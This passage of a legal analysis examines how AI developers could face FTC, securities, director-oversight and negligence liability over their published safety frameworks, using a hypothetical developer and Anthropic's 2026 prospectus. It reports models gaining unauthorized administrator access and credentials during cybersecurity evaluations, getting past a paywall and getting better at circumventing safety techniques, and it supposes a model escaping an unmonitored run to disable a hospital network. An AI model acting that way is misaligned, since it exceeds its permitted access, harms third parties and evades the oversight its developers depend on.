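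The appeal matters to AI developers because the two juries' methods would produce very different penalties for a safety framework. Suppose Larkfield knew about the gap in its monitoring, 500,000 people in New Mexico use its chatbot, and 12 hospitals there would not have bought it if they had known about the gap. The maximum penalty would be $60,000 if a jury counted only the hospitals, but $2.5 billion, more than Larkfield's annual revenue, if it counted everyone who might have seen the sentence. Even at $570 per person, the penalty would be $285 million.

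### The case that fines are a cost of business

Investors have taken most of these penalties calmly. Meta's shares rose 5 percent in early after-hours trading following the $375 million verdict, which Fortune (2026) called a tiny fraction of the company's $201 billion revenue in 2025. Meta's settlement with the states over harm to children, at up to $17.1 billion, was 1.17 percent of its market value (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*). Facebook announced strong quarterly earnings on the same day as its $5 billion settlement in 2019. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that the settlement did little about what Facebook had gained from its data practices. Even after paying a large fine, a company can profit from breaking a promise if it gained more than the amount of the fine.

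The orders also have a mixed record. After hackers took control of accounts including Barack Obama's in 2009, a 2011 order required Twitter to have a security program with outside assessments. In July 2020, a teenager and several accomplices got into Twitter's internal tools and took over Obama's account again, along with those of Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, later alleged that the company had never complied with the order.

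Facebook's outside assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had known since late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The firm may have reached this conclusion partly because assessors could rely largely on what management told them, as the lawyer Megan Gray showed in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). A company could therefore pass its assessments for years while violating the FTC order that required them.

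### The case that orders changed practice

In its 2019 order against Facebook, the FTC tried to fix this weakness. The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Simons and colleagues argued that a court would probably not have ordered the changes to the board, since the FTC could not have shown that the existing board was illegal.

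In May 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2019 order as well, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy program. Facebook disputed the accusation. The accusation is evidence that the order did not reform Facebook, but it is also a sign that the new assessments caught problems the old ones might have missed.

In October 2020, shortly before the FTC announced the settlement, Zoom began offering the end-to-end encryption it had already claimed to provide, probably in large part because of bad publicity. Similarly, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that Meta significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the litigation, before the court had ordered anything.

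There is little research on this question. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies, who cited FTC enforcement as one reason their firms took privacy more seriously. The officers had an interest in the importance of their own departments, and they were respected people at leading firms, so the finding may not hold for more careless companies. A better study would compare companies under FTC orders with similar companies that had none. This is hard to do because the public sees little of the assessors' reports and a few giant firms account for most of the famous cases.

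Repeat violations are also inconclusive evidence of whether these orders work, because regulators watch a company under an order more closely and are likelier to catch it, and the company might have behaved even worse without the order. Still, little in the record suggests that a fine alone changes much. The more promising orders let an outsider check what the company was doing or required a specific feature that users could see.

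### What would carry over to AI safety frameworks?

Platforms' promises often resemble those in AI frameworks. Facebook's promise to audit suspicious apps, like Larkfield's promise about safeguard S, described what the company would do internally to protect people from misuse of its product. Zoom's encryption claim was a technical statement about a system that customers couldn't inspect. Regulators and juries treated both as promises a company must keep, and that reasoning is no harder to apply to AI companies.

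A privacy promise protects users' own data, so the people who read and rely on it are mostly the ones harmed when the company breaks it, whereas a promise about catastrophic risk mainly protects people other than the company's users. New Mexico's child safety jury could ask how many teenagers would have stayed off Instagram had they known the truth. A jury asked how many people would have stopped using Larkfield's chatbot had they known about a gap in monitoring might reasonably answer "hardly any," even if the gap endangered the whole state.

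The harm may also not have happened yet. Facebook wronged millions of people when it shared friends' data without permission. If Larkfield releases a model without safeguard S and nobody uses it to make a weapon, there is no injured person to present to a jury. Courts that set penalties for breaking FTC orders consider the injury to the public, the company's good or bad faith, its ability to pay and what it gained from the violation. Larkfield's gain might be a few months' lead over a rival, which is harder to value than advertising revenue.

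Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for privacy. Twitter began using phone numbers collected for security for advertising in 2013 and paid a penalty in 2022. New Mexico's $25 billion judgment concerns statements made between 2010 and 2021, and the state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about seven months. A penalty that slow would concern a model the developer had already replaced many times, and money could not undo a catastrophe that happened in the meantime.

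Google and Meta, two of the companies with safety frameworks, are already under 20-year FTC orders from their privacy cases. Because those orders protect personal information, the FTC could probably seek a fine at once if Meta lied about who could read people's conversations with its chatbot. A lie about testing its models for biological weapons risks would most likely count as a first offence.

Courts can do more than impose fines. The New Mexico child safety judgment requires Meta to stop users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots, and to report on its compliance twice a year for five years. But the judge refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because restricting only Meta would put it at a competitive disadvantage. He also worried that strict age checks on Meta alone would send users to other platforms. Larkfield would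 make the same argument against any order to delay a model while its rivals released theirs.

The judge was more willing to keep existing protections in place. Meta may not weaken the judgment's minimum standards during the five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. SB 53 lets Larkfield drop safeguard S by publishing a new framework with a justification, but under an order like Meta's, Larkfield would first need permission from the state or the court.

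## Can investors sue over safety statements?

Investors can sue a developer that lied about safety if the lie cost them money on its shares. Securities law requires companies to tell the truth about matters that affect the value of their stock, though it doesn't require them to be safe. Damages rise with that value, so a claim against a large developer could run to billions of dollars. Anthropic became an obvious target in November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq.

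### What an investor has to prove

Most investor fraud suits rest on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule, which DLA Piper (2026) sets out in a guide to securities claims about AI, prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A company also breaks the rule if it leaves out a fact that readers need in order not to be misled by what it did say. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court listed what an investor must prove:

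- a material misrepresentation or omission;
- scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness;
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance on the misrepresentation;
- an economic loss; and
- loss causation, meaning that the misrepresentation caused the loss.

Suppose Larkfield's shares now trade on a stock exchange, and an investor sues over its claim to monitor every test run. Scienter is usually the hardest element to prove. The employee who wrote "every" without asking the engineering team was careless, which is enough under SB 53 but not under Rule 10b-5. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also requires investors to state facts in their complaint that support a strong inference of scienter. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.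 The Act usually bars investors from demanding internal documents until a judge rules that the case can go ahead. They therefore depend on former employees, journalists and regulators for evidence, such as an email telling Larkfield's chief executive about the unmonitored runs.

Shareholders can prove reliance much more easily than customers can. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. Under this presumption, someone who bought Larkfield's shares without ever opening its framework still relied on it indirectly, through the price. Investors in a private company can't use the presumption because no active market sets the share price. They must show that they relied on the statement themselves.

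Only people who bought or sold shares can bring a private claim under the rule. A shareholder who bought before Larkfield published the false sentence and kept the shares cannot sue, even if the shares later become worthless. The SEC can bring a case without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

### How a disaster becomes a claim about earlier assurances

Suppose a model escapes during one of Larkfield's unmonitored runs and disables a hospital network, and Larkfield's shares fall from $50 to $38. People who bought shares earlier could argue that they overpaid because the price reflected Larkfield's claim to monitor every run, and that they lost the excess when the accident revealed that the claim was false. Their suit would be over the false statement, because the escape itself isn't securities fraud.

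The amount buyers overpaid may be much smaller than the $12 fall. If the price would have been $47 had Larkfield admitted from the start that it covered only 80 percent of its runs, each buyer overpaid by $3 a share. The other $9 might reflect the cost of lawsuits and lost customers. Investors would rather claim the full $12, arguing that Larkfield hid the risk of an accident like this one and that the accident then happened.

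BP's shareholders tried a version of that theory after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. They alleged that BP had misled them about its safety program, and a federal judge in Texas let some of those claims proceed. But in 2014 he refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class. Their method of calculating damages assumed that none of them would have bought the shares if they had known the true risk, but some might have bought them anyway. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

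The judge did allow a class action by investors who bought after the explosion, when BP was understating how much oil was leaking. BP settled for $175 million, having already paid the SEC $525 million over the leak estimates. Investors therefore had more success suing over BP's statements about the size of the spill than over its earlier assurances that it was operating safely.

### Which safety statements are too vague?

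In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after regulators barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. The investors cited Cigna's code of ethics, which stressed the importance of obeying the law, and its statements that it had compliance policies. The federal appeals court in New York called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and ruled that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

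Hewlett-Packard's investors lost a similar case in 2017. The company had promoted its ethics code under its chief executive, Mark Hurd, who resigned after an investigation into his expense reports and his relationship with a contractor. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found the code "inherently aspirational." It also noted that SEC rules had pushed companies to publish such codes, and worried that treating them as guarantees would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

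Larkfield could argue that its framework should be treated like an ethics code because SB 53 required the company to publish it. But SB 53 also requires Larkfield to follow the framework, so investors have more reason to expect compliance than they do with an ethics code. Larkfield's sentence about monitoring also describes a practice rather than an ideal.

Investors have done better when they could check a company's safety statements against a record. After an explosion killed 29 people at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, investors alleged that the company had published misleadingly low injury rates while telling them that safety came first. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million. In the BP case, one of the surviving allegations was that the company had overstated how widely it applied its new safety management system, which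 did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon.

In 2022, Boeing settled with the SEC over a statement that sounds like puffery. After a 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." An internal review had already identified a flight control function as a safety issue, and Boeing had begun redesigning it. The SEC alleged that the company misled investors by leaving this out. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC used a statute that covers negligence, so it did not have to prove scienter.

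A company can still defend a specific phrase if it explained what the phrase meant. General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, had called their cars "fully driverless" although remote operators sometimes assisted the cars. A federal judge in Michigan held that the phrase was not false because the companies had said it meant the car had no safety driver and had disclosed the remote operators, according to Alston & Bird (2025). A narrower version of the suit continued, according to Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026). The Daily Journal discusses another case, in which Tesla won dismissal of a suit over its statements about the safety, timing and abilities of its self-driving technology. Developers may also benefit because AI performance is hard to measure, which can make it hard to show that a claim about it was false, as Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising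 Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* points out.

Even if a claim based on a vague statement survives a motion to dismiss, it may fail later. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over general statements about its integrity and its handling of conflicts of interest. In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the share price. Two years later an appeals court decertified the investors' class because the bad news that moved the price was much more specific than the statements they were suing over. A claim based on Larkfield's "We build for safety at every step" would have the same weakness if unmonitored test runs caused an accident.

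### When a warning misleads

A company can also mislead investors by warning them that something could happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. The next month Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it had described earlier, including possible security failures, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit revived the investors' suit in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

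Facebook made a similar mistake in its annual report for 2016. It warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that its warning concerned harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling, so the decision still binds federal trial courts in California.

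Some courts are less strict. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reasoned that investors read risk warnings as statements about the future, not as reports on what has already happened. But the Ninth Circuit's rule is the safer guide for a developer based in San Francisco. If one of Larkfield's models had already broken out of a test environment, the company would be taking a risk by telling investors only that its models "could" escape.

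### The SolarWinds case

The closest precedent for a suit over a safety framework is *SEC v. SolarWinds*, because it centered on a description of security practices that the company posted on its website. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In its "Security Statement," it told customers that it enforced strong passwords, limited employees' access to sensitive systems, monitored its network, and followed recognized standards for security and software development.

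Hackers working for Russian intelligence later hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, in an attack known as Sunburst. As many as 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The company disclosed the attack in December 2020, and its shares fell about 25 percent in two days.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had misled investors in the company's Security Statement, blog posts, press releases and regulatory filings, including two reports about the cyberattack on the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024) notes that the SEC argued they would have broken the law even without the attack. By that reasoning, Larkfield's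 sentence about monitoring could be fraudulent from the day investors began trading on it, although private investors could not sue until they had suffered a loss.

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on whether the SEC's case could proceed, a stage at which he had to assume that its factual allegations were true. The National Law Review's *Judge Dismisses Most SEC Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* divides the ruling into claims about the company's conduct before and after the attack. Engelmayer let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed, focusing on what SolarWinds had written about passwords and access. The SEC alleged that the company had given many employees unnecessary administrator rights and that one of its passwords was "solarwinds123." To support its claim that Brown knew the statement was false, the SEC also cited internal presentations in which he and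 others had described serious weaknesses.

SolarWinds objected that it had written the Security Statement for customers. The judge answered that the statement was on a public website, where investors could read it too. Larkfield could expect the same answer if it argued that it had written its framework for officials and researchers.

The judge dismissed almost everything else. He considered the company's blog posts, press releases and podcasts too general to be fraudulent, and he found the risk warnings in its filings adequate. JD Supra's *SEC v. SolarWinds* explains that the claims about the company's disclosures after the attack also failed, because it had painted a "dire picture" of the attack from the information it had at the time. The SEC had argued that weak cybersecurity violated a law on internal accounting controls, but the judge held that this law covers financial accounting and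 not passwords.

On November 20, 2025, the SEC agreed to drop the remaining claim for good, and SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Other judges can follow the reasoning in the 2024 ruling, but they don't have to. Private investors had already settled their own suit against SolarWinds for $26 million.

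Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* concludes that if a company's public statements about security are detailed and specific, they must also be complete. Many statements in AI frameworks and system cards are detailed and specific in this way. A developer that describes who can reach its model weights, or how it reviews its models' activity, makes much the same kind of claim as SolarWinds did about access and passwords.

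### What a public offering changes

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement, or misleadingly omitted a material fact, when it took effect. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks that underwrote the offering can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

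| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement, including a framework or blog post | The registration statement |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold while the statement distorted the price | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
| Company's state of mind | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Reliance | Required, but usually presumed for widely traded shares | Generally not required |
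| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company can reduce damages by proving another cause |

Section 11 would cover the sentence about monitoring if Larkfield repeated it in the prospectus, but publishing the framework on its website would not be enough. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. Investors could therefore challenge an opinion from Larkfield that the remaining risk is low if the registration statement did not disclose that the company had not tested it.

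The 1995 Act normally gives companies a safe harbor from private suits over forward-looking statements, including statements of their plans. A company can use it if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the statement, or if investors can't show that it knew the statement was false. Larkfield's promise about safeguard S would probably qualify in an ordinary quarterly report. But the safe harbor excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), so it would not protect the same promise in an IPO prospectus. Larkfield might still be helped there by an older, judge-made doctrine, under which a specific warning can make a related prediction immaterial.

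### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Much of what Anthropic wrote about its safeguards would be hard to attack as too optimistic. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company called them "incomplete" and said that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." The words "have been" disclose that the safeguards have already failed at times, so Anthropic avoided Alphabet and Facebook's mistake of describing a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred.

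Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to obtain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

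The company added that it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. An investor might do better to sue over this reassurance than over the warnings around it. It is a factual statement about the results of an investigation, and it would be false if Anthropic's files contained such evidence. Investors could also look for serious incidents that Anthropic knew about and left out of the prospectus. In the nonprofits' complaint, filed a week before trading began, Platkin LLP cites a report that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Such an incident would help investors only if it was material and omitting it made the prospectus misleading.

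Anthropic was less reassuring about its ability to keep its commitments, warning that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." If Anthropic released a model without a safeguard that its policy required, it would cite these passages in its defense. Investors could answer that a general warning about the pace of progress doesn't disclose a specific decision the company had already made.

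In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. That explanation would be misleading if Anthropic already had internal evidence that its current models met the threshold. Investors might explore that possibility because METR had said that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. But they might have trouble showing a loss. Faster research is a commercial advantage as well as a danger, so understating it could have kept the share price down and let them buy shares for less than they were worth.

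Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger a good deal in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Even if that is right, a court would not hold Anthropic liable for its tone. Investors would need to identify a fact whose omission made the filing misleading. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." In a securities case, however, warnings about AI risks are more likely to help the company.

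### What the offering could cost

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If investors proved a material misstatement in the registration statement, their damages under Section 11 would depend largely on what the shares were worth when they sued. If the shares were worth $73, the loss would be $10 a share, and damages could reach about $9.8 billion if every buyer still held them. That is about 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

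The calculation never starts above the offer price. An investor who bought at the first day's close of $97.17 and still held the shares at $73 would have lost $24.17 per share but could claim only $10. An investor who had sold at $78 before the suit could claim up to $5 per share. Anthropic could reduce these amounts by proving that something else, such as a slump in technology stocks, caused part of the fall.

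Under Section 11, investors who still hold their shares can recover little or nothing if the shares are worth more than the $83 offer price when they sue. The price dipped below $83 during the first week of trading, but by December 4 it was about 45 percent above the offer price, or roughly $120, Fortune reported. A Section 11 suit filed that day would mainly have helped people who had sold during the dip. Someone who bought at $120 and later sold at $90 after a safety scandal would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and therefore prove scienter.

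No investor appears to have sued over the offering as of December 5, 2026. Investors must file a Section 11 claim within one year of when they discovered the misstatement, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. Before then, the FTC's inquiry or the confidential reports that developers send to state regulators could provide useful evidence. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as creating a two-sided disclosure regime, with public documents on one side. If a developer reported a danger to a regulator but denied it to investors, the confidential report would be strong evidence of scienter.

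Tracing may also become harder with time. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a Section 11 plaintiff must own shares issued under the registration statement in question. Plaintiffs can easily show this while the offering's shares are the only ones on the market, but it becomes much harder once employees and early investors start selling theirs.

### Can shareholders sue the directors?

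Shareholders can also sue a company's directors for failing to oversee safety, even if nobody made a false statement. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring the company's main legal and safety risks, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders usually bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

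In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, but the board had no committee for it and no process that required managers to report on it. A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

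These suits usually fail because shareholders must show bad faith, and a board with a weak system is in a much better position than a board with none. SolarWinds' directors won dismissal in 2022. They had assigned cybersecurity to committees, though the committees had done little, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. SB 53 could make it easier to show a violation. If Larkfield's directors knew that the company was about to release a model above threshold T without safeguard S, they would be knowingly letting it violate a statute.

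Suing may be one of the few ways Anthropic's outside shareholders can influence its board. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares.

### Whose losses count?

The main objection to relying on investors is that they sue to protect the value of their shares, which can conflict with public safety. If Larkfield drops safeguard S and launches ahead of its rivals, and its shares rise, no shareholder has a loss to recover, however dangerous the model is. After an accident, Rule 10b-5 would compensate people who overpaid for shares, but not the patients whose hospital lost its network. The company normally pays any settlement from its own funds or insurance, so current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating former ones.

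Chakravorti similarly criticizes Anthropic's prospectus for covering the risks of AI to the company's shareholders but not the risks of its products to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

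Investor suits can still benefit the public because they involve so much money. A 10 percent fall from Anthropic's first-day closing price would have cut the value of the shares it had just sold by about $9.5 billion, while SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Lawyers who work for a share of the recovery have a strong incentive to look for false statements after such a fall, but almost none while the price is rising, which may be when a developer is taking the greatest risks.

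## Can a framework set the standard of care in a negligence case?

Negligence law compensates people injured by someone else's carelessness, including people securities law doesn't protect, such as the patients of a hospital that lost its network. They can win without having bought anything from the developer or read its framework, even if everything the developer published was true. In a negligence case, a framework is mainly evidence of the standard of care, which is what a reasonable developer would have done in the circumstances.

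Suppose Larkfield finds that its new model has crossed threshold T and releases it without safeguard S. A man with no scientific training uses the model to make a known biological weapon and releases it in a railway station. A commuter who has never used the chatbot spends two months in hospital. To win damages from Larkfield, the commuter must prove that:

- Larkfield owed the commuter a duty to take reasonable care;
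- it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been;
- the breach caused the injury; and
- the injury is a kind of harm for which the law awards damages.

A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest.

### Does a developer owe a duty to strangers?

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Developers already have this duty, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), and owe it to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. But people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Larkfield would argue that the danger came from the attacker, and the commuter would answer that Larkfield added to it by releasing the model.

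California courts have accepted a similar answer before. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the radio station because its contest had created the risk. Larkfield would point out that the teenagers were reckless, while the man at the railway station meant to hurt people.

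Larkfield may still be liable even though someone else deliberately committed the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse, and developers' own warnings make it hard to argue that they couldn't. Larkfield's framework describes threshold T as the point at which a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, which is what happened in this case.

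But foreseeability may not be enough to establish a duty. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California courts have also weighed the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community and the availability of insurance. Some states have protected gun manufacturers from liability for easily foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI too. A court worried about ruinous liability could decide that Larkfield owed the commuter no duty, even though Larkfield had described the risk in print.

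### The developer's own rules

Larkfield's promise about safeguard S is a rule it made for itself. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the police department's bulletins on emergency driving. It reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is workable. Breaking such a rule doesn't prove negligence by itself, because an organization may ask more of its staff than the law does.

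Larkfield's promise would be useful evidence under this approach. By committing to the filter, the company indicated that it could build one and still run its business. It would have trouble convincing a jury that the filter was impractical unless something had changed since it published the framework.

Other states give internal rules less weight. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat Wal-Mart's safety manual as evidence of what the company recognized as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Virginia's courts go further. Since *Virginia Railway & Power v. Godsey* (1915), they have generally refused to let plaintiffs use a company's private rules to prove the standard of care.

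How the commuter can use a framework also depends on its date. If Larkfield adds a stronger filter after the attack, section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents the commuter from using that improvement to prove negligence. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying safety improvements for fear that the changes will be used against them in court. But if Larkfield had required the filter in an older version of its framework and removed the requirement before the release, the commuter could use the older version to show that the filter was feasible.

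### What other developers do

A jury can also compare Larkfield with its competitors, since falling short of an industry's usual precautions is strong evidence of negligence. Every framework in METR's comparison covered safeguards on release, so if Larkfield released a dangerous model with no protection, it would be doing less than its competitors say they do.

However, custom means what companies do, and a framework may describe only what they intend to do. The commuter would need evidence that competitors actually ran such filters. Anthropic, for one, has used filters against requests for help with biological weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The commuter would also need an expert witness to explain the technology, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers.

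The commuter could win even if no competitor used a filter. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather warnings that had sent other tugs to shelter. The owners argued that most tug companies didn't supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway because a good receiver was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting one.

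In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the same idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If the precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, *P* is the amount of the reduction. Suppose the filter would have cost Larkfield $100 million in engineering and lost sales, and would have cut the chance of an attack that does $50 billion of harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. One percent of $50 billion is $500 million, five times the cost of the filter, so Larkfield was negligent to skip it. Nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably, and juries don't need to put numbers on them. The framework therefore helps the commuter more, because it shows that Larkfield once thought the filter was worth having.

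In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. They focus on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a companion document for generative AI, NIST suggests that companies devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan would be liable for any damage that followed, and that many developers already appear to be in breach.

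Their general point is right, but this conclusion goes too far. NIST describes its framework as voluntary, and a jury could decide that a reasonable developer might handle a risk differently. A missing plan also creates no liability unless a plan would have prevented the injury. The commuter would do better to point out that most developers' frameworks set conditions for halting a release, which suggests that developers consider such conditions practical.

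### Can a promise create a duty?

Someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under Section 323 of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who undertakes to provide services that someone else needs for protection can be liable for performing them carelessly. The person is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk or if the victim was hurt because they relied on the help. Section 324A extends this rule to harm suffered by third parties. For instance, a company hired to inspect a factory's elevators may be liable to a worker hurt in one if the inspection was careless.

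The commuter might invoke section 324A, arguing that Larkfield undertook to protect the public when it promised safeguard S. Larkfield would reply that promising to put a filter on its own product was not a service to anyone. The Restatement also leaves open whether a promise is enough if the promisor never begins to carry it out. The commuter's argument would be stronger if Larkfield had installed the filter and then switched it off.

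*Paz v. State of California* (2000) is a discouraging precedent for plaintiffs. A condominium developer had agreed to install a traffic signal as a condition of building, but the work was delayed, and a motorcyclist was hurt in a collision at the intersection. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim under section 324A because the delay had not made the intersection any more dangerous and nobody had relied on the developer's agreement.

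The commuter can distinguish *Paz* because Larkfield made the dangerous product itself, whereas the condominium developer had failed to fix an existing danger. But that argument depends on Larkfield's release of the model, and Larkfield may owe a duty for the release under the ordinary rule even without the promise. The promise adds more if somebody relied on it. Suppose the attacker had used the chatbot through his university, and the university would have installed its own filter if Larkfield hadn't promised one. Section 324A covers harm that a third party suffers because of such reliance, so the commuter could sue even though the university relied on the promise and the commuter didn't.

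### Does breaking SB 53 prove negligence?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published frontier AI framework, so Larkfield broke the law when it skipped the filter. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence under a doctrine called negligence per se. Section 669 of the Evidence Code requires that the violation caused the injury, that the injury is of the kind the law was designed to prevent, and that the victim belongs to the group the law was designed to protect. Larkfield could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

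No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 qualifies. The commuter would argue that the legislature made developers follow their frameworks to prevent mass injuries, and that it meant to protect the public. Section 669 doesn't require a statute to give victims their own right to sue, so the commuter can make this argument even though only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's fines.

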